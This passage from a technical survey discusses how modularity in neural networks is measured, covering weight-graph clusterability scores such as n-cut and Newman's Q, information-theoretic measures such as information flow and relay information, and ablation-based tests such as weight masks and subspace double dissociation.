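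Filan and colleagues also looked for a link between clusters and sub-tasks. They trained networks on a task with two separable parts, in which each image showed two digits side by side and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name that digit, the difference was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. This fits the idea that a modular task leads to separate groups of neurons.

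A control experiment weakens that interpretation. Filan and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of pure noise. After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, a slightly larger difference than for real digits. The difference disappeared when there were 60,000 random images, too many to memorise. Training therefore seems to make the weights more clusterable only when the network learns the data. But random labels have no sub-tasks for the clusters to match and nothing for a network to generalise, so a low n-cut is poor evidence that a network's clusters match sub-tasks or that the network generalises.

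Some clusters may only reflect depth. When the networks were divided into just two groups, no trained network had a significantly lower n-cut than its shuffled versions. This is probably because the two-way split with the lowest n-cut divides a deep network between an early layer and a later one. Shuffling the weights within a layer doesn't change the total weight between two layers, so the same split gives the shuffled network the same n-cut.

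The 2020 study also disabled the neurons in each cluster one layer at a time. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, disabling some of these groups reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and by more than disabling random sets of the same number of neurons in 100 trials. Disabling many others made little difference. The experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it did not show what the important clusters do.

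### Same function, different score

The more basic problem is that a connection's weight does not measure how much information it carries. Many neurons are ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with zero. Suppose that two digit-readers are linked only through ReLU neurons with biases of −100, whose weighted inputs never add up to more than 10. These neurons always output zero, so the readers exchange no information, but the graph still includes all their connections. Raising the biases to zero would allow the neurons to pass information without changing Q, the n-cut or the eigenvalues.

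The same problem affects inputs that never change. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always blank, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the output but still count as edges. Filan and colleagues left out neurons that had lost all their connections to pruning, but that step does not remove neurons that have connections and never fire.

Scaling up a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and scaling down its outgoing weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the graph drastically. For example, a chain of an input, two ReLU neurons and an output, with no biases and three connections of weight 1, has an n-cut of 0.67 and a Q of 0.17 when cut in the middle. Multiplying the first ReLU neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, then doing the reverse for the second, changes the three weights to 10, 0.01 and 10. The chain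 still gives the same output for every input, but its n-cut falls to 0.001 and its Q rises to 0.4995, almost the maximum. By these scores the two halves are practically separate, although everything the output receives still passes through the middle connection.

Filan and colleagues recognised this problem. When they used a penalty to train networks towards a low n-cut, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each step so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size. Otherwise training could have lowered the penalty by rescaling alone. The objection is less serious for networks trained without the penalty, because ordinary training doesn't specifically reward a lower n-cut. Even so, two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, and fixing the scale only determines which version is measured.

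Rotating the activations can make modules disappear from the graph. Suppose two linear neurons each carry one of two independent signals. The weights form two separate paths, and Q is 0.5. If the activations are rotated by 45 degrees and the next layer undoes the rotation, every weight has an absolute value of about 0.71. The same division into two modules now has a Q of 0, although the network still handles the two signals independently.

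### How sparse must the connections be?

These examples show that structural and functional modularity can, in principle, differ. Béna and Goodman used the two-digit task to test how the two are related after ordinary training. They built a network from two subnetworks and controlled the number of connections between them, rather than searching for groups.

In the first version of the study, from 2021, each subnetwork had 100 neurons and received one digit for five time steps. The subnetworks were recurrent, meaning that activations at one step feed into the next, so they could pass information to each other while processing their digits. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between them from one to the maximum of 10,000 in each direction. The training method could move connections to more useful places but kept their number fixed. Each subnetwork produced an answer, and the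 network used the answer from the subnetwork with the highest output.

They then measured how strongly each subnetwork was linked to each digit in three ways:

- **Retraining.** They placed a bottleneck of five neurons between each subnetwork and its output. After training, they froze everything else and retrained only the connections from the bottleneck to the output, to see how well each subnetwork could report each digit. Without the bottleneck, even an untrained subnetwork did very well, because its activations retained so much of the image.
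- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5 per cent of weights that were best at reading a given digit and counted how many lay in each subnetwork.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar the subnetwork's activations remained.

For each measure, specialisation is the subnetwork's score on its own digit minus its score on the other digit, divided by the sum of the two scores. It is 1 if the subnetwork is linked only to its own digit and 0 if it is linked equally to both.

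Specialisation increased with Q on all three measures, but was clear only at extreme sparsity. On the retraining and correlation measures, it began to rise only when Q was above 0.49 out of a possible 0.5, meaning that fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections were in use. On the weight-mask measure, it began to rise earlier, but not substantially until Q was above about 0.4 (p below 0.11). A network with a Q of 0.35 could have practically no specialisation, even though network scientists would usually take that value to indicate a clear division into groups.

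The threshold of 0.49 is less extreme than it sounds, because adding connections between the subnetworks changes Q very little near its maximum. With 100 neurons in each subnetwork, the threshold still allows 100 connections in each direction, and a single connection could carry the parity bit. The number of connections is therefore easier to interpret than Q. The threshold may also depend on the task. Béna and Goodman suggested that specialisation might need such sparse connections because the subnetworks had only one bit to exchange, and proposed testing tasks that require more communication.

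### The 2025 version

The latest published version appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025 under a new title, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. The subnetworks now had 25 neurons each. Béna and Goodman kept the correlation measure but replaced the other two. For one new measure, they trained a separate network to read each digit from a subnetwork's activations. For the other, they trained a shared readout on both subnetworks, then removed one subnetwork to see which digit was read less accurately. They also corrected the scores for chance, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. For example, if a subnetwork's own digit can be read with 91 per cent accuracy and the other digit with 28 per cent, and guessing gives 10 per cent, the corrected scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the specialisation is the difference, 0.7.

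The 2025 version found the same main pattern. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply near the maximum, though this version does not give the 0.49 threshold. The emphasis of the conclusion changed more. The 2021 version concluded that imposing enough structural modularity does produce specialisation, while the 2025 version stresses that structural modularity does not guarantee it.

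The new version also examined what else affects specialisation. The subnetworks specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since each digit could then often be predicted from the other. They specialised more when the inputs were letters and each subnetwork had its own set. Smaller subnetworks and fewer connections both encouraged specialisation. The number of connections was the main factor when each subnetwork received only its own digit. When both received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on size, appearing when one subnetwork was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

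Specialisation also depended on the output stage, and was greater when subnetworks shared an output layer than when they competed to give the answer. In the competitive design, one subnetwork often made all the decisions and so had to represent both digits, while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, though their measures do not detect it. They also acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure, and did not systematically test alternatives.

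They also measured specialisation at each time step. With many connections between the subnetworks, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate and then stayed level. When the images contained fresh noise at every step, so that further messages remained useful, specialisation kept falling. When only one digit had appeared, both subnetworks began to specialise in it. The weights, and therefore Q, were the same throughout each run, so no score computed from the weights alone could track these changes.

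## Can modularity be defined by the information that parts exchange?

The weights of a network show where signals could travel, but not what the signals carry. Modularity can instead be defined by measuring the information that parts exchange, so that a network is modular to the extent that more information passes within its modules than between them. This requires a unit of information, which has existed since the 1940s. It also requires a way to tell whether two parts communicate or merely vary together, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

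### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is before one observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. A neuron that is on for 5 inputs in 10 has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is on for 9 inputs in 10 has only 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, because guessing "on" is usually right. A neuron that is always on has none. The number of digits a computer uses to store an activation is irrelevant. If the next module reacts only to whether the activation is positive, the connection carries at most 1 bit.

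Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero if the variables are independent, and it is the same in both directions. In the two-digit task, if all ten digits are equally likely, each digit has an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and shares 1 bit with its own parity. An ideal reader therefore extracts 3.32 bits from its image and sends 1 bit to the other reader. The remaining 2.32 bits, which distinguish the five even digits or the five odd ones, stay inside the module.

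A score based on mutual information avoids two of the problems with weight-based scores. A neuron that never fires has zero entropy, so its connections add nothing to the score, and rescaling a neuron's output does not change the mutual information.

### Information within and between parts

In *On a Quantitative Measure for Modularity Based on Information Theory*, Polani, Dauscher and Uthmann tried mutual information as a measure of coupling in a simulated system of four on-off units, grouped in two pairs. At each step, a unit turns on with a probability equal to a weighted average of all four current states, in which the other pair's units count c times as much as its own pair's. They ran the system until it settled, then measured the mutual information between the two pairs' final states, which is how much knowing one pair's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It rose from 0 bits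 at c = 0 to nearly 1 bit at c = 1, where all four units usually end up in the same state.

Polani and colleagues also tried a wrong division, with one unit from each pair in each group. When c was small, these groups shared almost 2 bits, so the measure can be used to find the right division as well as to score it. They suggest that a pair is no longer a module once it shares more information with the other pair than its two units share with each other.

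Choosing the division with the least information between groups has the same flaw as minimising the weight between them, because putting every node in one group always gives the minimum. *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* (2011) gives the example of a network of four on-off nodes. Nodes 1 and 2 depend only on each other and themselves, node 4 depends on itself and node 3, and node 3 takes the majority value of nodes 2, 3 and 4. A model that treats {1, 2} and {3, 4} as separate loses 0.5 bits per step, because nodes 3 and 4 disagree half the time and node 2 then determines the majority. Treating all four nodes as separate loses 2.31 bits, and treating them as a single block loses nothing.

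The remedy in that paper is to choose the division that best predicts the system after a limited number of observations. Larger blocks have more parameters to estimate, which adds an error that shrinks as data accumulate. With very few observations, the best model keeps all four nodes separate. As observations increase, it joins nodes 1 and 2, then nodes 3 and 4, and finally all four. This gives a principled reason to prefer small modules, but the best division depends on how much data the observer has, so modularity is partly a property of the modelling problem.

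Newman's Q can also be interpreted in terms of information. *Modularity and Mutual Information in Networks* (2021) argues that Q and mutual information are essentially the same, and derives a family of related scores. Mutual information here measures how much the group at one end of a randomly picked connection reveals about the group at the other, when heavier connections are more likely to be picked. In the eight-neuron example, when the connections between groups have a tenth of the weight of the others, the two ends share 0.56 bits and Q is 0.41. When all weights are equal, both scores are zero. But this information is about where connections lead, not the signals they carry, so Q still doesn't account for silent neurons.

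### Common inputs and determinism

In a neural network, the mutual information between two parts is a poor measure of communication because both parts respond to the same input. If the two digits in the running example are always equal, two unconnected readers have 3.32 bits of mutual information. If the digits are set equal half the time and otherwise chosen independently, the readers still share 0.90 bits, nearly as much as a parity bit.

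Measuring the information that two parts B and C share once the input A is known, written I(B; C | A), removes the coincidences but also everything else. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the input fixes every activation, and given A, neither B nor C has any entropy left to share. Subtracting the information common to A, B and C from I(B; C) also leaves nothing, because all the information that B and C share is also shared with A.

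But one part can be useful to another even when the input determines the message it sends. The numbers 7,919 and 6,421 determine their product, so in this strict sense a calculator that multiplies them gives its user no information. The user still learns something, because having the two numbers is different from having their product. To capture this difference, a definition has to make B's message uncertain even when A is known.

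That requires an intervention, which means setting B rather than only observing it. One first runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. One then runs it again, replacing B's value each time with a random draw from that record, regardless of the input, and observes C. The information that B sends to C is

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [P(c | do(b)) / P*(c)],

summed over all values b and c. Here do(b) means that one has set B to b, and P*(c) is how often C takes the value c across all the interventions.

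In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) had already defined this measure for general systems and called it information flow. They compare it to tracking a river by adding a dye not naturally found in it, but caution that information flows, unlike water, do not simply add up. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) used the formula to measure how strongly learned concepts influence a classifier's output.

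*Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* shows why observation is not enough to tell whether parts exchange information. It compares two systems, each with two on-off units. In the first, each unit copies the other's state, and in the second, each unit flips its own. If one unit starts on and the other off, both systems alternate between the same two states forever, so an observer can't tell which one has communicating parts. Changing the state of one unit by hand reveals the difference in one step.

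### Three one-bit cases

A calculation with single bits shows where the interventional measure works and where it fails. A is a fair coin toss, and B copies A. C follows one of three rules. The last rule is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

| Rule for C | I(B; C), observed | I(B; C given A), observed | B set at random, averaged over A | B set at random, A known |
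|---|---|---|---|---|
| C copies A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C copies B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C = A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The two observational measures cannot distinguish the first rule from the second, but the interventional measure separates them correctly. However, it gives 0 bits for XOR, even though C depends on B. Whether B is set to 0 or 1, C is 1 for half of the coin tosses, so B alone gives no information about C. If the measure also takes A into account, it gives 1 bit, because flipping B while A stays fixed always flips C.

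The reference distribution P* also matters. In normal operation A and B always match, so C is always 0. Comparing the results of the interventions with C's normal distribution would make the formula divide by zero and return an infinite amount of information.

Ay and Polani analysed nearly the same circuit, in which two copies of a source bit feed into an XOR gate. The source shares 0 bits of information with the output once we observe one copy, but 1 bit flows from the source to the output if we intervene to hold that copy fixed.

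*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses such a case to object to information flow. A link of zero strength should be removable, but without the link from B, the gate could not output 0 for both values of A. The paper also shows that adding A to Ay and Polani's formula does not help. The formula then sets A by intervention and lets B follow as usual, so B can no longer vary and the flow is again zero.

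Their own measure compares the working system with one in which someone has cut the wire from B to C and fed the loose end with random values of B at their usual frequencies:

strength(B → C) = Σ P(a, b, c) log₂ [P(c | a, b) / Σ P(b′) P(c | a, b′)],

where the inner sum runs over the values b′. For the three rules it gives 0, 1 and 1 bits. It can differ from the last column of the table when the bits are uneven, because it weights each combination of A and B by how often it really occurs. If A is 1 only a tenth of the time and C is 1 only when both A and B are, cutting the wire gives 0.33 bits, and setting B at random with A known gives 0.05. Ay himself returned to the problem in 2021. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, argues that conditional mutual information often misreports causal flow because it conditions on information unrelated to the channel in question, and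 proposes a revised version.

The two-digit task contains an XOR, since the network has to determine whether two parities match. Each parity bit alone gives no information about whether they match, even under intervention, but the two together give the answer. A score that summed the information over single links would therefore treat the comparison as disconnected from both readers.

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, define information flow so that a message cannot vanish and then reappear. A simple definition that checks each wire separately would allow this. In their example, a message bit M is combined with a random bit Z. One wire carries M XOR Z, another carries Z, and the receiver recovers M from the two, although neither wire alone carries any information about M. Their definition therefore counts information as flowing along a wire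 if its signal depends on the message once the signals on some other wires are known. The definition uses only observations. It identifies the message's path but does not measure the amount of information flowing, which a modularity score needs.

Partial information decomposition describes such cases in more detail. It splits the information that two sources provide about a target into information that only one of them provides, redundant information that both provide, and synergistic information that is available only from the two together (*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, 2026). For example, two identical digits provide redundant information, while the two parity bits provide only synergistic information.

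Another objection to every interventional measure is that setting B independently of the input creates combinations that may never occur in normal operation. Ay and Polani compare two circuits in which X and Y are always equal. In the first, the output copies X. In the second, it copies X if X and Y agree and is random otherwise. The circuits behave identically in normal operation, but with Y held fixed, the flow from X to the output is 1 bit in the first and 0.31 bits in the second. Training does not directly control how a network responds to combinations that never occur, so part of the score may be accidental. However, those responses are relevant if the aim is to predict how a network will handle new combinations.

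### From a measure to a modularity score

The amount of information that B sends to C can be extended to a score for a whole network. One could take every way of splitting the network's neurons into two groups, measure by intervention how much information the groups exchange, and correct for very small groups having little to send. The split with the least exchange would define the modules. The modularity score would be the average exchange over all splits divided by this minimum, so it would be high if the modules exchanged far less information than the groups in a typical split.

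Testing every two-way split of a network takes too much computation. A network of 20 neurons has 524,287 such splits and one of 100 neurons has more than 10²⁹, and each split requires many runs of the network. A random sample of splits would be enough to estimate the average. An evolutionary search could look for the minimum, using a quicker proxy such as the connection weights to pick candidate splits.

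The procedure is still a sketch that has not been proven and has been tried only on toy cases such as coin tosses. It doesn't specify how to correct for small groups or how to handle modules that span several layers and exchange information in both directions. The ratio is also infinite if two groups exchange nothing. Most seriously, the XOR case shows that the measured exchange can be zero for two parts that depend on each other, so the search might choose a split for the wrong reason.

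The result also depends on how the values for B are chosen. Using values recorded during normal operation measures how much information the connection carries in use. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) instead feeds a layer maximum-entropy noise, in which every value is equally likely, and measures how much of it reaches the next layer. This comes closer to measuring what the connection could carry. For example, if the second digit were always even, its parity message would never vary and the connection would carry 0 bits in use, but it would carry 1 bit if 0s and 1s were sent equally often. Janzing and colleagues also distinguish actual from potential influence, and they prefer to measure actual influence, partly because rare values are hard to measure.

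### Relay information

Another approach asks which neurons carry the information that a network uses for a particular job. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, divide a hidden layer into a set R and the remaining neurons, O. The relay information of R is the information shared by the true label, the network's output and R, given the state of O:

I_R = I(label; output; R | O).

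Including O prevents the measure from counting neurons that merely copy the ones relaying the information. Calculating relay information separately for each digit shows which neurons matter for recognising a 3 and which for a 7.

With 20 neurons, checking every set means over a million calculations. Hintze and Adami use a greedy algorithm instead. It starts with all the neurons in R, tries removing each in turn, permanently removes the one whose removal loses the least information, and repeats until none are left. This takes 210 calculations, or about 30 seconds on a desktop computer compared with 24 hours for the full search. Fewer than 0.9 per cent of the sets held more information than the one the algorithm chose.

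They tested the method on a network whose modules they knew. They trained ten small networks, one to recognise each digit, and joined them without further training into a network with 20 hidden neurons, two from each. The method correctly identified the pair of neurons for each digit. In an ordinary network of the same size, trained on all ten digits at once, the information about each digit was spread haphazardly over many neurons, and any modules would have overlapped heavily.

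To check the measure, they disabled sets of neurons and recorded the damage. Relay information explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in damage in the composed network and at least 45 per cent in the ordinary one. So the measure tracks function, but less well in networks without clean modules, which are the usual case.

The greedy search handles redundancy poorly. If three neurons carry the same information as two others, removing any one of the five loses no information, and the algorithm may keep either set. When neurons carry information only in combination, removing the first destroys all of it, so the rest then seem worthless. Hintze and Adami compensate by crediting each neuron with the total information lost up to its removal. Relay information also describes the flow from input to output rather than between modules, so it can assign neurons to jobs but does not measure what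 modules exchange.

### Single neurons and rotations

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, apply mutual information to single dimensions of a representation, such as neurons. They call a representation modular if each dimension carries information about at most one factor, for example an object's colour or its size. For dimension i, let mᵢ_f be its mutual information with factor f, and θᵢ the largest of these values. With N factors, the score is

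1 − Σ mᵢ_f² / (θᵢ²(N − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. A neuron with 2 bits about the first digit and 1 bit about the second scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. One with equal information about both scores 0, and one with information about only a single digit scores 1. The average over all dimensions is the score of the representation. (A related score for networks with routers measures how closely the choice of module matches the sub-task.)

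A high score does not mean the representation is complete. If every neuron encoded the first digit and none the second, the score would be 1, so Ridgeway and Mozer also test how easily a simple classifier can recover each factor. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) calls the formula ad hoc and notes that it is undefined for a single factor and usually gives noisy representations too high a score. The formula is also undefined for an XOR neuron, which signals whether two parities match. Such a neuron has no information about either parity alone, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

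Rotation is a deeper problem, and it affects every measure that treats neurons as the units. If two neurons hold the independent parities a and b, they share 0 bits, and each scores 1. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, each neuron has half a bit about a and half a bit about b, so both scores fall to 0, and the neurons share 1 bit. Relabelling the contents of one module does not change these information measures, but mixing the contents of two modules can. This is a reason to define modules as subspaces. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports ablation results in which subspaces separate jobs that single neurons do not.

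### Estimating information in trained networks

All the examples so far use variables with a few possible values, whereas activations are continuous. An exact real number can hold unlimited information. *The problem of infinite information flow* proves that, under mild assumptions and for a wide class of systems, the conditional mutual information between continuous variables is either zero or infinite. In those systems, conditional mutual information can show whether information flows but not how much.

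The usual solution is to sort the activations into bins, but the measured information then depends on the number of bins. An activation spread evenly over its range has 1 bit of entropy with two bins, 3.32 with ten and 6.64 with a hundred. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes the Ridgeway–Mozer score with 20 bins and 10,000 examples. The position of the boundaries matters too. Before their 2023 study, Hintze and Adami split each neuron's activations at the median, which makes every neuron appear to carry a full bit. In the 2023 study they grouped them into two clusters instead.

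Information is hard to estimate for large modules because they can have far more possible states than the dataset has examples. With two bins per neuron, 20 neurons have about a million possible states, while MNIST has 70,000 images. Hintze and Adami argue that their estimation errors are small because the labels have an entropy of only 3.32 bits. In a much larger layer, however, nearly every image would produce a unique pattern, so simple counting would indicate that the layer contains full information about the label even if the network were untrained.

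Another option is to make the information finite by adding noise. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds a small random number to every hidden activation, which hardly changed the accuracy of its convolutional networks on MNIST. With noise, the input no longer fixes every activation, so B and C can share information even when A is known. But that information is mostly about the noise. If C responds only to whether B is positive, small disturbances to B will rarely change C's response, however much C relies on B.

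A newer method trains a helper network to tell real pairs of activation patterns from shuffled ones. If T is the number that the helper assigns to a pair, the mutual information is at least

E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T],

where E is an average over pairs, and training the helper raises this bound towards the true value. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, used it to create modules. They trained a recurrent network to remember two independent bits while keeping the estimated information between two groups of its neurons low. In a second task, a network had to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals.

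The networks performed well and developed clear functional modularity, but only moderate structural modularity. The division of labour appeared in the correlations between activations before it appeared in the weights. These tasks suit the method because two independent memories need not share any information. If the sub-tasks had correlated inputs, the penalty would also discourage each group from representing its own input accurately. Because the estimate is a lower bound, training could reduce it without reducing the true amount of information.

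Researchers have applied information decomposition to language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) records the activity of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and ranks them from most synergistic to most redundant. For one mixture-of-experts model, it ranks experts instead of heads. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that ablating the synergistic heads disproportionately damages performance on complex tasks, compared with ablating redundant ones.

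The ranking therefore seems to reflect something the models use, but the method behind it makes drastic simplifications. It reduces each head's output to a single number per word or word fragment, the output's overall size. It also examines heads in pairs, because decomposing the information across all of them at once is intractable. Pairwise analysis can miss a dependence among three heads, just as any two of three bits can look independent when one is the XOR of the other two. The common-input problem also remains, since all the heads respond to the same text, and a ranking from synergistic to redundant does not show which heads belong together in a module.

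## How can one test whether parts of a network do separate jobs?

The most direct way to find out what a part of a network does is to remove it and see what goes wrong. This is called ablation, and it usually means setting the part's activations or weights to zero. For example, ablating one group of neurons in the two-digit task might ruin only the reading of the first digit.

Suppose a network reads two digits, and damaging one part of it harms its reading of the first digit but not the second. This is weak evidence for two modules, because the network might read both digits with the same neurons and the first might be harder to read. Mild damage anywhere would then spoil the first reading before the second. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms only job A and damage to part B harms only job B.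 A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, because the first digit cannot be both harder and easier to read than the second.

### Activity is not function

A network can carry information that it does not depend on, so looking for neurons that respond to one thing more than to another, as researchers often do, can mislead. Saha and colleagues show this with ten recurrent networks that they trained to judge noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a context signal that determined which of the two to report. They found the direction in activation space that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for colour. The two directions accounted for 77 and 76 per cent of the variation in the evidence, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent.

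A neuron whose activation never changes carries no information, but ablating it could still harm every job at once, because later neurons may need that constant input to reach their thresholds.

Ablation results can also be misleading. If two parts can each do a job alone, removing either one does no harm, so both look useless. And if a neuron's activation is usually around 5, setting it to zero may do some of its damage because zero is an abnormal value for that neuron, not because information was lost.

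In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Casper and colleagues scored clusters of neurons for importance and coherence. A cluster's importance is the drop in overall accuracy when it is disabled. They measured its coherence by the range between the smallest and largest drops in accuracy across image classes. The range is wide if disabling the cluster greatly reduces accuracy on 3s but not on other digits, and zero if accuracy drops equally on all digits. They compared both scores with those of random clusters, which matters because accuracy on a fragile class would drop after almost any damage. A coherent cluster provides only half of a double dissociation, which also requires a second cluster with the opposite pattern.

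### Learned weight masks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) removed individual weights instead of neurons. They argued that the weights do the computing, while neurons can act as wires that several computations may share.

Csordás and colleagues start with a trained network and freeze its weights. They pick a sub-task and train a mask, which is a set of on-off switches, one for each weight. A switch can keep or remove its weight but cannot rescale it, and each switch starts with a 90 per cent probability of being on. Training adjusts these probabilities so that the masked network does well on the sub-task, while a penalty pushes them down, so a switch should stay on only if the sub-task needs its weight. They then invert the mask, which removes only the weights that the sub-task needed, and test what the rest of the network can still do.

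One study tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function comes up twice. For the first question, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. An extra input specified the operation. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, which suggests some specialisation. With only the weights kept by the mask for addition, an ordinary feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably harder to separate.

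For the second question, each network received four numbers and had to output two separate sums, a + b and c + d. One adder would have been enough for both. These are the accuracies after Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the first sum:

| Network | Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All the others | 20% | 94% |
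| LSTM | Those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All the others | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. Masks trained on the second sum gave nearly the reverse result, so this is an almost perfect double dissociation. It also reveals a flaw in the network, which has learned addition twice. A double dissociation shows that two jobs use separate parts of a network, but it doesn't show that the jobs are different.

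Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair of numbers at a time so that it could reuse the same adder, which it could not do for both pairs at once. The LSTM could have computed the sums one after the other, but even when they forced it to, it used separate weights. Across the experiments, sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the functions were alike. They suggest that this is because reuse requires routing. Both pairs of numbers would have to reach the adder in the same format, but in a standard network the weights that move a signal also transform it.

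The same method provided tentative evidence about systematic generalisation. In the SCAN test, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained a mask on a restricted set, such as one where "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on combinations outside that set, although the full networks could handle them and the restricted set still illustrated all the rules. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. The researchers concluded that the networks had weights specific to particular combinations rather than general rules.

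That conclusion depends on the mask revealing what the network uses. Training a mask searches a vast number of subnetworks, and the penalty favours small ones. If a network contained both a general rule and a smaller shortcut sufficient for the restricted set, the mask might keep only the shortcut. The results for the two sums are more secure, because the inverted masks show what the network can do without the selected weights.

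Csordás and colleagues also found weights that served a single class in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and barely changed on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

### Grouping neurons by causes or by effects

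A mask requires the researcher to name a sub-task. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead looked for groups of neurons with similar functions, whatever those functions were. This raises the question of what makes two neurons similar. They compared four answers:

- The neurons' activations rise and fall together across images.
- The same changes in the pixels affect both neurons.
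- Both neurons affect the same outputs.
- The effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the activation of the other.

The first two are "upstream" measures, based on what drives the neurons, and the last two are "downstream" measures, based on what the neurons do. Lange and colleagues calculated each of the four with and without a correction for differences in scale, giving eight measures for every pair of neurons in a layer. They then used Newman's Q to divide the layer into clusters. They did this for 249 small networks trained on MNIST.

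The upstream measures mostly produced similar clusters of neurons, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream clusters matched the downstream clusters poorly. This mismatch was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

In the two-digit task, for example, two neurons might both respond to a 4 in the first image, while one drives the parity bit and the other drives the final answer. Grouping neurons by what activates them would put these two together, even though they have different effects. So a network whose neurons separate the features of its input may not separate its jobs in the same way. MNIST is a poor test of which grouping is better, because recognising a single digit may have no modular solution. The downstream measures also describe the effects of tiny changes, which can differ from the effects of removing a neuron.

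Dropout increased Q more than any other method Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to reduce Q by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near copies of one another, presumably because this protects the network against losing any one of them. This may explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made weights more clusterable. Lange and colleagues point out that such redundancy has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

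### Modules as subspaces

All these methods treat single neurons or weights as the units, so they can miss modules spread across the same neurons. Saha and colleagues therefore look for modules among subspaces.

They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result, z = Qh, into a block for job A, a block for job B and a remainder. They allow three kinds of matrix:

- **Permutation.** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
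- **Rotation.** Q can mix neurons but preserves all lengths and angles.
- **Bounded linear map.** Q can also stretch and shear the space, within a limit on its condition number, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

To learn Q for a recurrent network, they attach a simple readout to each block and train Q and the readouts together, so that block A is sufficient for task A and block B for task B. They then test the result by ablation. At every time step they set one block to zero, convert the activations back with the inverse of Q and let the network continue.

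The double-dissociation index is the smaller intended drop in accuracy minus the larger unintended drop, with negative results counted as zero. In the motion and colour networks, the average accuracy was 87.2 per cent on both jobs. Removing the motion block reduced it to 50.8 per cent for motion and 83.6 per cent for colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 55.8 per cent for colour and 84.6 per cent for motion. The intended drops are therefore 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. That is high for this task, because guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the intended drops can hardly exceed 37 points. Only the linear map achieved this score, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

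The main experiment used networks that had each learned 11 short tasks from neuroscience. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks had softplus neurons, whose activations are never negative, and others had tanh neurons, whose activations lie between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had found clusters of specialised neurons in the softplus networks but not in the tanh networks.

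| How the activations were divided | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By unit, according to each neuron's activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By learned permutation | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
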